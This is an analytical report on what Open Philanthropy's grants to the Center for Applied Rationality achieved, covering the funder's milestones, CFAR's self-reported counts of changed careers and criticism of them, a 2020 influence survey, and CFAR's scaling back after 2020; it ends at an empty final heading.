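# What Open Philanthropy's grants to the Center for Applied Rationality achieved: retrospectives and criticism

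## What Open Philanthropy funded and how it said it would judge the results

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has taught courses in clearer thinking since 2012. Between 2016 and 2020 Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025), gave it about $2.4 million in general support for the organisation as a whole. Open Philanthropy hoped that CFAR's workshops would draw talented people into careers that do a great deal of good, above all in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe.

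CFAR grew out of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley nonprofit, which described its work as basic research on the technical questions that smarter-than-human AI raises (MIRI, 2016). According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk, and in 2011 Anna Salamon, who had worked at MIRI since 2008, volunteered to do something about it. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant page, *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC*, lists Salamon and the MIRI researcher Andrew Critch as co-founders of CFAR. CFAR's standard course, the mainline workshop, is residential, lasts about four and a half days and takes applicants from any field, with groups usually of about 32 people. CFAR held seven of these workshops in 2013, nine in 2014 and four in 2015, and by July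 2017 it counted 909 alumni. From 2015 it also ran the MIRI Summer Fellows Program (MSFP), a longer training for people who might become researchers at MIRI.

In December 2016 CFAR committed itself to a single cause, AI safety. Salamon (2016), in *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety*, argued that the field already had enough people who endorsed it but too little good collective reasoning. CFAR would therefore teach thinking skills to the fairly small groups already working on threats to humanity's survival: machine-learning students and researchers; students in the effective altruism (EA) movement, which tries to find and do what helps others most; and rationality enthusiasts. She ruled out using the workshops to spread CFAR's own opinions about AI strategy, because she thought nobody yet had opinions good enough to copy. After talking to visitors at an open house, she added that the aim was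 "explicitly AI Safety". She told a worried reader that the general workshops would continue, partly because CFAR valued an independent rationality community and partly because it needed the fees.

The new focus brought CFAR closer to what Open Philanthropy cared about most, but it also made success harder to detect. Open Philanthropy planned to look for career changes, and someone who already works on AI risk can learn to reason better about it without changing careers. CFAR also did a good deal of recruiting. In 2018 it began running AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) with MIRI, a series of workshops to find and train people for technical alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. CFAR (2019) reported that AIRCS took about a third of its staff time, and that AIRCS and MSFP together made up about half of its workshop output in 2018 and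 2019.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy lists seven grants to CFAR, worth $4.3 million in all. Three were for general support and four for summer programmes for gifted teenagers.

| Awarded | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 |
| July 2016 | General support, including $120,000 for EuroSPARC | $1,035,000 |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 |
| January 2018 | General support | $1,000,000 |
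| January 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 |
| February 2020 | General support (exit grant) | $375,000 |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 |

SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a two-week American course for high-school students, many of them high scorers in mathematics competitions. EuroSPARC, an eight-day European pilot on the same model, became the European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR), a two-week course for about 40 students aged 16 to 19. CFAR wrote in a late 2019 financial overview that SPARC and ESPR were legally part of CFAR but had their own money and managers.

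Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)*, the last row of the table, records a grant to CFAR of $700,000 over two years, made more than two years after the exit grant. Open Philanthropy was evidently still willing to send money through CFAR, but SPARC ran separately, so the grant is weak evidence of what the funder thought of CFAR's own workshops. Open Philanthropy also gave ESPR $510,000 after it left CFAR in 2019, and later another $4,715,000, part of it for an alumni residency in London. Good Ventures' *SPARC — General Support* records a final $180,000 paid directly to SPARC in August 2024, which it labels an exit grant. Open Philanthropy plainly still supported teaching applied rationality to mathematically gifted teenagers when it stopped supporting CFAR.

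### The reasoning of 2016

CFAR planned to spend most of the first general-support grant, $720,000 of $1,035,000, on organisational improvements over two years. It would raise salaries, hire an executive assistant and someone to run operations, use outside accountants, and reduce the time senior staff spent selling workshop places. Another $95,000 was for half the cost of a new employee who would split the week between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics, and $100,000 was for workshop scholarships.

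Open Philanthropy thought the repairs were necessary because it judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected of grantees. It based this judgment on conversations with CFAR's staff and others who knew the organisation. It saw only limited improvement over the previous two years, with MSFP as a possible exception. Two months earlier, it had expressed the same doubt about the SPARC grant, because the logistics manager it was paying for would report to CFAR.

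Open Philanthropy funded CFAR anyway, mainly because it hoped the workshops would create a talent pipeline. People would come to a workshop and learn about effective altruism or grow closer to it, and some would then change their career plans. Open Philanthropy gave three cases in which it thought something like this had plausibly happened. It also shared CFAR's values and goals, and thought CFAR was poorly funded compared with similar groups, since the 2015 winter fundraiser had gone badly and left very little in reserve. It believed other donors were unlikely to pay for organisational improvements on this scale.

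The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. Conversations with CFAR, and remarks by the institute's co-founder Max Tegmark, suggested that CFAR's workshops had played a significant role in the institute's founding. The 2015 summer programme also appeared to have brought new researchers to MIRI. The founder of Wave, a start-up that cuts the cost of sending money abroad, had described CFAR as influential in the company's success.

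These are reasonable grounds for a bet, and Open Philanthropy claimed only that they were plausible, but they are thin evidence. The claims about the institute and Wave rest on testimony from CFAR itself or from people who liked its workshops. Open Philanthropy did not estimate what the people in any of the three cases would have done without CFAR. Tegmark, for example, might have founded an institute anyway. Even if CFAR helped Wave, that is little evidence of a pipeline into AI safety.

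When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it guessed that CFAR's help with recruiting for MIRI might be quite valuable. Before publishing its reasoning, it finished an evaluation of MIRI and arrived at a "substantially lower estimate" of that value, though still a very uncertain one. That autumn, MIRI told supporters that its own $500,000 grant from Open Philanthropy was not a full endorsement, and that the funder disagreed with parts of its research approach. Recruiting for an employer is worth only as much as the work the recruits go on to do. CFAR accepted this point in 2019, when it wrote that its impact had disproportionately benefited MIRI and that readers who thought little of MIRI's research should rate CFAR lower accordingly.

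Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly attract people without experience in AI or machine learning. It wanted more people with that experience to work on the risks of advanced AI, and it was highly uncertain how valuable people without it would be to the field.

### The tests

By the end of the first year Open Philanthropy hoped to see a substantially more effective organisation. It also hoped to see alumni doing highly impactful work who credited CFAR with some part of their decisions, planning or success. The decision on renewal would turn on milestones that CFAR had proposed itself:

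- publish figures on its impact, especially on significant changes of plan among alumni;
- improve its accounts and financial reports;
- send quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to the board, and put annual reviews and plans on its website;
- raise money better, with an improved donor database and closer ties to large donors.

If CFAR managed this, renewal was likely. If it did not, Open Philanthropy might still continue on the strength of some unforeseen achievement.

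Only the first milestone concerns the grant's purpose, and even that one required publication without setting a level of results. CFAR could have met the other three by being well run, without changing anyone's career. Open Philanthropy's questions for its own follow-up went further. It planned to ask how many changes of plan CFAR had documented and which were the most significant, whether MSFP and similar efforts had led to hires at MIRI, and whether groups working on AI risk reported new staff or donors whom CFAR's programmes had influenced. It would also ask how impressive the scholarship holders were and how likely they would have been to attend without a scholarship. For EuroSPARC, it would ask about the quality of the students, whether they enjoyed it, and what the instructors thought.

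These are good questions, but Open Philanthropy did not set thresholds for them, such as how many changed plans would justify a million dollars. The only explicit counterfactual on the list is about workshop attendance. The comparison matters most for careers, but there the stated goal was only to have alumni who "attribute some aspects" of their decisions or success to CFAR, which leaves the alumni to judge what CFAR caused.

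Open Philanthropy renewed its support in January 2018, a month after CFAR published an impact report with counts of changed careers. It wrote that CFAR had "largely met its milestones for organizational improvement". It did not say which milestones CFAR had missed, though the annual reviews may have been one, since CFAR appears to have published none for 2016. Open Philanthropy also published no answers to the questions it had posed in 2016. Still, it had judged CFAR's management to be below its usual standard 18 months earlier, and its finding that CFAR had since made most of the promised improvements is a real result of the first grant.

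For the second grant, Open Philanthropy said it would judge CFAR primarily by whether it provided "adequate evidence of its programs resulting in improved career trajectories". This test no longer covered the state of CFAR's accounts and focused instead on the purpose of the funding. CFAR had to gather the evidence of its own success, and Open Philanthropy did not say what would count as adequate.

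### The exit

Two years later, Open Philanthropy recommended $375,000 as an "exit grant", a last payment that gives an organisation time to find other funders. The grant page repeats the 2018 description of CFAR and of Open Philanthropy's interest in it almost word for word, then adds that the money will provide about one year of operating support. Open Philanthropy does not explain there why it ended its support or whether CFAR had passed the 2018 test. It may have found the evidence of improved careers inadequate, found the evidence adequate but the improvement too small for the price, or left for other reasons. The grant investigator had also changed, from Nick Beckstead to Claire Zabel, but this does not establish why the funding ended.

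In its overview from late 2019, CFAR wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded it at about $500,000 a year since 2016 and had decided not to continue general support "at this time". The overview adds nothing about Open Philanthropy's reasons. CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020, so the exit grant alone would have lasted a little over three months. The "one year" makes sense only if it refers to CFAR's total funds, which were about $1.4 million, including cash, expected grants and reimbursements due from MIRI. CFAR said it was looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks.

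In the same season, CFAR acknowledged that it had limited ability to track the effects of its workshops, and that even in the clearest cases neither staff nor participants could say with confidence what would have happened otherwise. It also thought it had been bad at explaining its goals and its way of having an impact to funders and others. A funder that had asked for adequate evidence could reasonably have stopped funding CFAR at that point. But that is an inference, and a change of priorities at Open Philanthropy would explain the end of its funding about as well.

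Open Philanthropy appears never to have published an evaluation of the three grants. The nearest thing is a survey its staff ran between September and November 2020, after the exit. They invited 242 people whose careers they or their advisers thought especially promising, and 217 answered. Most of those invited worked on protecting the long-term future or were interested in it. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* placed CFAR in a "second tier" of influences on these people, with OpenAI and the web forum LessWrong. The career-advice group 80,000 Hours, local EA groups and several others scored well on many of the survey's measures, while CFAR did as well or better on some and worse on others.

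Each respondent named the four factors in life that had most increased their expected good influence on the world. Fewer than 16 of the 217 named CFAR. This was still enough for fourth place among all the organisations, people and writings Open Philanthropy had tallied, before it weighted the answers by how valuable it thought each respondent's career. Open Philanthropy counted AIRCS and MSFP half towards CFAR and half towards MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. Respondents also reported bad experiences with rationalist organisations and writings more often than with others, though Open Philanthropy did not publish a separate figure for CFAR.

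This is mildly good news for the grants. Most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, so they overlap with the first grant and the start of the second, and CFAR's contribution was visible among people the funder rated highly. But Rose warned that the survey captured mostly success stories and very little about people who had turned away. Respondents were also judging their own histories, and the rankings do not adjust for what each organisation cost, which a funder would need to know to judge whether another million dollars would be well spent.

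## CFAR's counts of changed careers and the objections to them, 2016–2020

In January 2017, half a year into the first general-support grant, CFAR (2017) published case studies of alumni whose work related to threats to humanity's survival. Most included a guess at what the person would have done without CFAR. Patrick LaVictoire, a researcher at MIRI, had attended a workshop in 2012 while choosing between academia and data science. The workshop helped him decide to leave academia for Silicon Valley and strengthened his existing ties to people around MIRI. He later attended MIRI's own workshops, co-wrote a paper and joined MIRI in 2015. LaVictoire guessed that CFAR had raised his chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%, though he did not expect to be well calibrated on such questions. On those figures, it would be fair to credit CFAR with about half of his move.

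Other alumni mostly said that without CFAR they would have changed careers later. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's work on how to reason about unproved mathematical claims, thought he would most likely have joined MIRI half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. Jessica Taylor, another MIRI researcher, put the chance that she would never have joined at between 10% and 50%. These guesses are more candid than most testimonials, but CFAR chose whom to profile, and an organisation with hundreds of alumni will have some success stories whatever its usual effect.

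In *Metrics and Milestones*, its plan for the 2016 grant, CFAR promised Open Philanthropy that it would devise measures within six months and publish them within a year, along with concrete targets. The measures would cover participants' satisfaction, their efforts to do good, their personal effectiveness, CFAR's reputation among alumni and donors, and the staff hours each workshop took. The impact report came out in December 2017, about five months after the one-year deadline. It covered only the good that alumni did and set no targets.

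### Counting changed careers

CFAR surveyed its alumni in May 2016 and again, with more room for written answers, in June 2017. It asked whether their positive impact on the world had grown because of CFAR and, if so, what they now did differently and how CFAR had brought this about. Staff then read each person's answers and judged

1. whether the person's current path was high-impact,
2. whether it was substantially better than the old path, and
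3. whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change.

Anyone who met all three criteria had an "increase in expected impact", or IEI. A path could qualify on its future promise if the person was taking concrete steps toward it. Donors qualified if their giving to effective charities rose by $5,000, or their planned giving rose by 5% of their income, compared both with what they gave before and with what they would have given without CFAR. Staff added a few people after talking to them.

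CFAR found 159 such people among its 894 alumni, or 18%.

| Main type of work | People |
|---|---|
| Donations | 32 |
| Preparing for a career in technical AI safety | 28 |
| Other EA careers | 27 |
| EA and AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI, as staff or collaborators | 15 |
| CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |

Counting the 13 people at CFAR and its student programmes is partly circular, because a new workshop instructor does good only if the workshops do. The 28 people preparing for work in AI safety had neither a job in the field nor a record of relevant work. Without these two groups, 118 people remain, or 13% of alumni. The count also gives a $5,000 donor the same weight as the founder of a nonprofit. CFAR recognised this problem and tried rating each person from 0.1 to 10, but it thought real differences in impact exceeded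 a factor of 100 and could not settle whether someone at the top deserved a 10, an 80 or a 200.

About half of the alumni did not answer the survey, but CFAR kept them in the total of 894. It also recorded about a quarter of respondents as having no IEI because they had written too little for staff to tell. Both choices lower the count. However, the rate among respondents, somewhat over a third, cannot be applied to nonrespondents, because people who felt they owed CFAR something had more reason to reply.

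Self-report probably biases the counts the other way. The survey asked people to reconstruct, sometimes years later, why their lives had changed and how much CFAR, which many of them liked, had contributed. A commenter on CFAR (2017), the organisation's review of its year, objected that self-reports are notoriously unreliable and that CFAR had not listed this among the limitations. CFAR's staff also made the final judgment on every case, at a time when CFAR was using its results to raise money. Even honest staff could have overcounted, because "substantially better" and "significant role" leave a lot of room for interpretation. CFAR did not describe any check on the coding by outsiders.

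The count also has no negative scores. If a workshop led someone to leave valuable work for something less useful, that person scored zero, the same as someone CFAR had not affected.

CFAR also looked at how the IEI group differed from the other respondents. Of that group, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or attended an alumni workshop since April 2015, compared with 7% of the others. People involved in EA or the rationality community before their first workshop were more than twice as likely to have an IEI (32% against 14%). On the weighted scale, a participant in one of the special AI programmes gained about 3.3 times as much as a participant in a mainline workshop. CFAR warned that such figures do not establish causation, because people who are keen on the subject are more likely both to keep coming back and to end up in high-impact work. The warning applies especially to the AI programmes,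 which sought out people interested in AI.

### What would have happened otherwise

The interviews were the more careful half of the report. In July 2017 CFAR approached 29 of its highest-impact alumni, favouring those whose work related to existential risk and whom it had plausibly influenced. It left out people whose impact came mainly from working at CFAR. Of the 29, two did not reply or did not want a profile, and five turned out to have followed a path that CFAR had not much affected. CFAR profiled the other 22.

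CFAR had picked these alumni partly because its influence on them looked plausible, but a 20-minute conversation ruled it out for five of them, about a fifth of those who took part. Similar conversations with everyone in the IEI group might well have shortened that list.

Interviewers asked each person what "counterfactual you" would be doing without CFAR. This was a good question because people like to think they would have done something worthwhile anyway, which discourages them from giving CFAR too much credit. Interviewers also asked about other influences, and CFAR sent each two-page profile to its subject for correction. Staff then considered separately how much good the person was likely to do and how much of it was due to CFAR. For 13 of the 22 people, they judged the gain to be at least comparable to the value of a new hire at an EA organisation.

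Outsiders could not check that judgment, because the profiles were private. CFAR had also included 12 of the 22 people mainly for work it expected them to do later. It acknowledged that it might be wrong about how much impact anyone had or how much of that impact was due to CFAR. It also acknowledged that a small sample of successful people would tend to miss those whom CFAR had set back.

Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety, nine of them on technical questions. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and for eight it was already a major focus. CFAR's staff had also seen most of the 22 as especially promising when they first arrived. At least in its best AI safety cases, then, CFAR helped people who were already close to the field to take a job in it, take one sooner or work better once there. Four of the nine technical people had been influenced most by a special AI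 programme, although such programmes made up only about a ninth of what CFAR ran. Helping people in this way can be valuable, but those who already care about a subject are also the most likely to enter it without help.

In a comment under *We're on the cusp of being able to maybe buy a permanent venue*, Salamon suspected that donating to CFAR was among the best ways to bring more talent into work on AI risk. She argued that more donations would pay for more free programmes, which could target people useful to AI safety, and that the benefit would rise almost in proportion. She added, "I don't know a good way to measure or establish that as such". A reader asked whether donors should then expect another 22 such alumni in the coming year, and what it took for CFAR to count someone as "affected". These were the right questions, because past successes are weak evidence of what further donations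 will achieve.

### Measuring minds or careers

Some critics thought CFAR was measuring the wrong thing. *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, the opening post of a LessWrong thread, started from CFAR's theory that better thinking leads to better action. If workshops changed people's thinking a great deal, the author argued, the change should show up on established psychological tests. The post proposed using the Big Five, a personality questionnaire, and Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual-puzzle test of abstract reasoning. IEI depended on people's memories, and because CFAR had invented it, nobody could use it to compare a workshop with anything else.

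Dan Keys, CFAR's research analyst, replied that CFAR had already used the Big Five in a 2015 study of its participants. Conscientiousness had risen by 0.24 standard deviations and neuroticism had fallen by 0.17. These effects are small at most by the usual convention in psychology, though some commenters found them notable for a course of about four days. The largest effect was on one of CFAR's own measures, which asked whether people's emotions help or hinder them. The results are some evidence that workshops change people, but they too are self-reported, and people who sign up for a self-improvement course may already be improving.

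The author then asked why the 2017 report had dropped these measures, and complained when no answer came. Keys eventually explained that CFAR still collected the data and was analysing a couple of years of it, but the 2017 report covered only the good that alumni did in the world. He regarded the standard tests as a check that the workshops were having some effect. They were little help in improving a class, because results arrived months later, one workshop was too small a sample, and CFAR was not really trying to raise conscientiousness. Another commenter pointed out that attempts to train the kind of intelligence measured by Raven's matrices have nearly all failed.

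Keys was right that no existing test captures what CFAR meant by rationality. But this left CFAR with a standard measure that it did not care much about and a measure of careers that it had devised and scored itself. The two measures can also give different results. A commenter on *Is there some kind of metric tracking net positive impact* thought the workshops had generally been good for the people who attended, but that CFAR "performed somewhat poorly on its main goals".

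In April 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund (2019), which makes grants from EA donors' money to projects meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, recommended $150,000 for CFAR. The manager who wrote up the grant credited the introductory workshops with recruiting people and making some of them more competent, but most valued the standards of good argument the workshops had spread through the EA and rationality communities, an effect that neither measure captures. The manager doubted that this would last, because the founding staff had left or stepped back, the remaining staff seemed less interested in the introductory workshops, and CFAR was struggling to attract talent. The fund still recommended the grant, partly because CFAR had skipped its autumn fundraiser and might otherwise have to let staff go.

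The manager who made this judgment was well informed and close to CFAR. The write-up disclosed that the manager worked on LessWrong, a floor away from CFAR's offices, and was technically a CFAR employee. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019), its account of that summer's grants, lists another recommendation of $150,000 for CFAR, though CFAR then got the money elsewhere.

### Alignment researchers and the value of MIRI's work

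By the end of 2019, CFAR had narrower figures that were closer to what Open Philanthropy cared about. CFAR (2019) reported that 12 graduates of AIRCS, the workshops it ran with MIRI, had gone on to jobs or internships in technical safety research. As far as CFAR could tell, AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these outcomes. Three of the 12, two interns and one full-time employee, had since left and were no longer employed as alignment researchers.

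CFAR also counted the technical alignment researchers at MIRI, CHAI at Berkeley, FHI at Oxford, and the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Of the 66 researchers, 38 had attended at least one workshop, and workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in the careers of at least 15.

The count of 38 makes CFAR look more important than the count of 15 does, but some of the 38 may have gone to a workshop because they already worked in the field or were about to. CFAR and MIRI were neighbours with a shared history, and most of MIRI's staff had attended a CFAR workshop by early 2017. The count of 15 is at least based on a judgment about cause, and 15 out of 66 is still a large share of a small profession. But "non-trivial" is a low standard that could cover both LaVictoire's doubled chance and a useful push to someone who would have applied anyway.

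CFAR, which admitted it had trouble tracking its effects, promised more detail in a "2019 Impact Data" document. It also planned a one-year trial of an outside advisory board that would review its progress and publish reports. It is unclear whether either appeared. CFAR guessed that about half of its impact lay outside career changes, in technical education, useful friendships and better reasoning about existential risk, but it described its evidence for these as less legible.

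Even a perfect count of researchers would not show how much good they did. MIRI had hired six AIRCS graduates by then, so CFAR's results depended partly on the value of MIRI's research, as CFAR accepted. Open Philanthropy had doubts about that research, while the Long-Term Future Fund, in April 2019, called MIRI "one of the most competent and skilled teams" working on the long-term future. The two funders could agree that a workshop had sent someone to MIRI and still disagree widely about what the workshop had achieved. MIRI had also decided in 2018 to keep most of its new results private, so outsiders had less evidence for judging its research.

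### Open Philanthropy's survey of 2020

In its survey, Open Philanthropy asked people with promising careers to judge CFAR alongside other influences on them. Advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity nominated most of the people invited. Some of these advisers worked for organisations that the survey covered, and Open Philanthropy named this as a possible source of bias. CFAR's leaders were among those who commented on the survey's design. Respondents received $200 for completing the survey, which probably took most of them about three hours, and their answers were not anonymous to Open Philanthropy.

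Respondents first described, in their own words, what had made them likely to do more good than their peers, and picked the four most important factors. Only then did they see a list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. They rated each from "hindered a lot" to "helped a lot" and chose the three that had helped most. Open Philanthropy added 1, 3 or 10 points for help and subtracted the same amounts for hindrance, so its scores could show harm, which CFAR's IEI could not.

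CFAR ranked fourth on the open-ended question, which respondents answered before seeing its name on a list. This counts in its favour, because people asked directly whether an organisation helped them may instead answer whether they like it. But few respondents named any given organisation, so the ranking is noisy, and the order looked fairly different when Open Philanthropy weighted respondents by the expected value of their careers, as it preferred to do.

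Open Philanthropy published only the ten highest scores on each measure, so it is hard to say how low CFAR scored on its weaker ones. It feared that publishing the rest would make low-scoring groups look worse than the evidence justified. This was considerate towards the groups, but it withheld the figures that would matter most to a donor choosing between them.

Credit for joint programmes was split equally between CFAR and MIRI in the survey, so the nine AIRCS careers of 2019 would count as four and a half for CFAR. But the equal split is a convention, and nobody had measured what each partner contributed.

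The survey also gives a reason to be careful with self-reports, including CFAR's. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth named an organisation, piece of writing or forum among the biggest factors in their lives, then ranked a different one above it when they saw the full list. These were able people who had spent hours on the questions, yet their account of what had shaped them depended on how Open Philanthropy asked. CFAR used the same survey that year for its own evaluation, but Open Philanthropy excluded those answers from its analysis.

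### What a changed career cost

Open Philanthropy's three general-support grants totaled $2.41 million, or about $160,000 for each of the 15 careers in which CFAR believed it had played a causal role. Many funders would consider that a bargain if it were the true cost of an additional alignment researcher.

This figure is not a cost per researcher, because the grants do not correspond to the career changes CFAR counted. CFAR's workshops go back to 2012, and CFAR did not say when the 15 people had attended, so some may have changed course before Open Philanthropy gave anything. The exit grant arrived after CFAR had made its count. Other donors, participants' fees and MIRI also paid for the programmes, and leaving their money out understates the cost of each career change.

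How much CFAR contributed to these career changes matters at least as much. If LaVictoire's guess were typical, about half of the 15 would have become alignment researchers without CFAR, and the figure would double to about $320,000. If CFAR had only brought most of them into the field six months earlier, as Garrabrant thought likely in his own case, the figure would be many times higher. It might also be lower, because CFAR wrote "at least" 15 and counted only five employers, and the same grants paid for workshops that may have helped people in other careers. Nobody has published data showing which of these corrections is largest.

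## The scaling back after 2020 and Anna Salamon's explanation of it

CFAR stopped holding regular workshops in March 2020 and did not resume them for about five years, apart from a short series in 2022. The pandemic was the immediate cause, but it does not explain why CFAR held so few workshops once people could meet again.

CFAR's finances were already uncertain. *Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future* (Telleen-Lawton, 2019), an overview published on 18 December 2019 during the year-end fundraiser, announced the end of Open Philanthropy's general support. The exit grant followed in February.

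CFAR began 2020 with a mainline workshop and an AIRCS workshop. According to its *December Newsletter* for 2020, in early March it cancelled all in-person workshops for the rest of the year, including one due to start within a week. That workshop was to have been a final test for trainee instructors, so CFAR also ended their training programme. It gave its staff a "workshop sabbatical" for study and outside projects, which it had wanted to do for a while.

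Around September the staff resumed work on teaching rationality on a small scale. They offered alumni coaching at $40 an hour and tried an online workshop for employees of Roam, a note-taking company. Logan Strohl was developing a slower approach to rationality, which CFAR compared to studying botany. Strohl quit at the beginning of 2021 and later advised people against working for CFAR to build their skills, calling it "unusually likely to be bad for you". By mid-2022 CFAR had a core staff of four, all part-time and paid by the hour.

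Other funders had made up at least part of the loss. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $212,000 for CFAR, from a grant round the fund ran with the technology entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Jed McCaleb. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Center for Applied Rationality*, by June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given CFAR more than $1.6 million, and Effective Altruism Funds had given it more than $300,000. The entry cites three of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, the earliest from the last quarter of 2019.

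$1.6 million would have lasted CFAR more than a year at the rate it had planned to spend in 2020. Some of the money may have been for projects that CFAR only housed, because the same entry's total for Open Philanthropy is correct only if it includes the grants for SPARC and ESPR. But CFAR held no fundraiser in the winter after it lost Open Philanthropy's support, which suggests that it was not badly short of money. Lack of money is probably not the main reason the workshops did not resume.

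### Was CFAR defunct?

On 28 May 2022 a LessWrong user asked, in *What is Going On With CFAR?* (2022), whether the organisation still existed. Its website had not been updated since December 2020. Salamon replied the next day, while at a small experimental workshop, that CFAR was not defunct and had no secret projects.

Salamon described a much looser organisation. Staff and trained instructors could use CFAR's money and venue for their own projects if a "telos committee" agreed that they had "telos", meaning roughly a strong sense of purpose about the work. They did not have to persuade many colleagues that the project was worthwhile. CFAR had scaled back by dropping whatever nobody had telos for, including the mainline workshops. One reader doubted that this was a good way to choose projects, arguing that much valuable work is boring and tiring for the people who do it.

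Salamon mentioned that Irena Kotíková, one of the instructors, might run a mainline workshop in Prague. That autumn Kotíková and John Steidley organised four workshops in a village about 90 minutes from the city. These were free, whereas *CFAR update and new CFAR workshops* (Salamon, 2025) gives CFAR's pre-pandemic price as $3,900. The organisers said they wanted to stop treating the workshop as a product. They also asked participants what they wanted, instead of starting from their problems, or "bugs", as CFAR usually had.

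In *2022 Czech Workshops*, Kingsley (2025) judged the workshops a success that "kept the fire going" for public workshops. Kingsley worked for CFAR, wrote this three years later and gave no figures. No regular programme followed, and CFAR (2025) said it had gone "pretty quiet" between 2020 and mid-2025.

### Why the workshops did not return

Salamon's most concrete explanation was that MIRI had mostly stopped recruiting. She wrote in the thread that in practice she had put more effort into helping MIRI find staff than into developing an art of rationality. With so little hiring at MIRI, recruiting for it was "no longer a viable model for impact".

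Salamon had given more detail in October 2021. MIRI had paid the direct expenses of AIRCS and lent it researchers because it needed to hire for particular research programmes, which it had since discontinued. Salamon thought the end of those programmes, more than the pandemic, was why AIRCS had not resumed after vaccines became available. In the same discussion, she agreed with a reader that for some years CFAR had been about 60% a hiring ground for MIRI.

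MIRI's change of course also makes it harder to judge the value of CFAR's earlier successes. Duncan Sabien, a former curriculum director of CFAR who had moved to MIRI, said in the 2022 thread that MIRI had hired a number of engineers for a large project, wound the project down and parted ways with them. It is unclear how many had come through AIRCS. The engineers may have taken what they learned to other safety work, but CFAR's count of hires stops in 2019, so it doesn't show whether they did.

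The end of recruiting explains the loss of AIRCS better than the loss of the mainline workshops, which CFAR had run for years before AIRCS existed. Salamon gave a more personal reason for not starting new mainline workshops, saying that she did not have "the fire" or quite the stomach for it. She thought the old workshops had given many people real value, but that CFAR had partly run into the same trouble as self-help movements since the 1960s. In December 2025, she wrote in *What’s going on at CFAR?* that she had changed her mind about what kind of organisation could make things better, though she found the change hard to put into words.

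Sabien was blunter, saying he thought "defunct" was a reasonable description if one compared CFAR with the organisation that had run between five and fifteen workshops a year. He thought CFAR had always been more about AI than general rationality, had not been serving its AI goals particularly well, and so "just kinda fizzled" as its members went their own ways. He estimated that CFAR was something like 10% of what it had been in 2018, and MIRI 70–90%.

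Sabien retracted some of his comments in the thread, explaining that Salamon's statements seemed to contradict them in many places. For example, he had thought two or three people were left at CFAR, while she named four and mentioned several occasional instructors. She also denied that CFAR had given up, but conceded that it had shrunk and changed so much that someone who said it had would not necessarily be uninformed.

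Sabien had left CFAR around the end of 2018 and said he could not speak for it, so the 10% figure is best read as an outsider's impression. As an estimate of public workshops in May 2022, it was if anything too high, since CFAR had held no mainline workshop for over two years. As an estimate of CFAR's resources, it was probably too low, since CFAR still had its venue and was open to hiring.

The two accounts agree that AI was CFAR's main focus in its last busy years. They differ on whether CFAR would have continued if MIRI had kept hiring. Salamon's explanation fits the dates somewhat better, because AIRCS was still running in early 2020 and had recently placed people in research jobs. However, she also dated her crisis about the work to 2020. The pandemic, her doubts and MIRI's change of plan came so close together that nobody can say with much confidence which would have been enough on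 its own to make CFAR scale back.

### Salamon's account of what went wrong

A reader of the thread asked what trouble CFAR shared with self-help movements, and Salamon (2022) answered in *Comment reply*. She tried to explain why CFAR had made less progress than one might have hoped towards an art of rationality that helps people with difficult problems such as AI risk. She called the post "personal guesswork", said that others at CFAR saw things differently, and had not consulted most of the people involved.

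Salamon argues that people understand so little about the mind that those who try to redesign their own can easily remove something they need. For example, a child may resolve never to be angry because a parent was. The mistake is hard to correct because the person has altered the same faculties they would use to notice it. Mixed motives make this worse, since participants may adopt a technique to belong and instructors may promote it because it gives them influence.

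CFAR had too few checks from outside the workshop that could have caught such mistakes. It kept a class if the staff found it convincing, students liked it and seemed changed by it, and the staff liked the change. It gave too little weight to whether the class helped anyone make lasting progress on a problem outside the workshop. Salamon thought most groups in CFAR's position would have drifted the same way, because testing a technique on real work is slow and often unrewarding, while people immediately admire a class that feels powerful.

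She had once hoped that participants' own goals would provide the missing test. But many wanted to do well in a career, a relationship or public speaking, where the first signs of progress often come from influencing other people or oneself. A technique can produce those signs without making anyone better at understanding the world, which is harder to do in mathematics or woodworking.

The goal of AI safety might also have kept CFAR honest, since Salamon cared a great deal about whether humanity survived, but nobody could tell soon enough for it to be useful whether a class had made AI safer. CFAR could quickly tell whether it had moved people towards careers in AI safety, impressed them, or made them more likely to defer to MIRI. Salamon believed that this feedback had shaped what she taught, even though she was sincerely trying to help people think and had told herself not to persuade them.

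Salamon made a partial exception for the programmes that supported MIRI's research, where techniques sometimes helped with actual work. One was Focusing, a method taken from the psychologist Eugene Gendlin, which helps people notice when the question they are working on is slightly wrong.

If Salamon is right, the career counts that CFAR gave its funders are weaker evidence than they seem. Open Philanthropy had asked for evidence of improved careers, and a workshop could produce it by persuading people without improving their judgment. Salamon did not blame the funder for this, but judging a grant by career changes rewarded the same results that she thought had misled her.

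### Internal double crux and "Bob"

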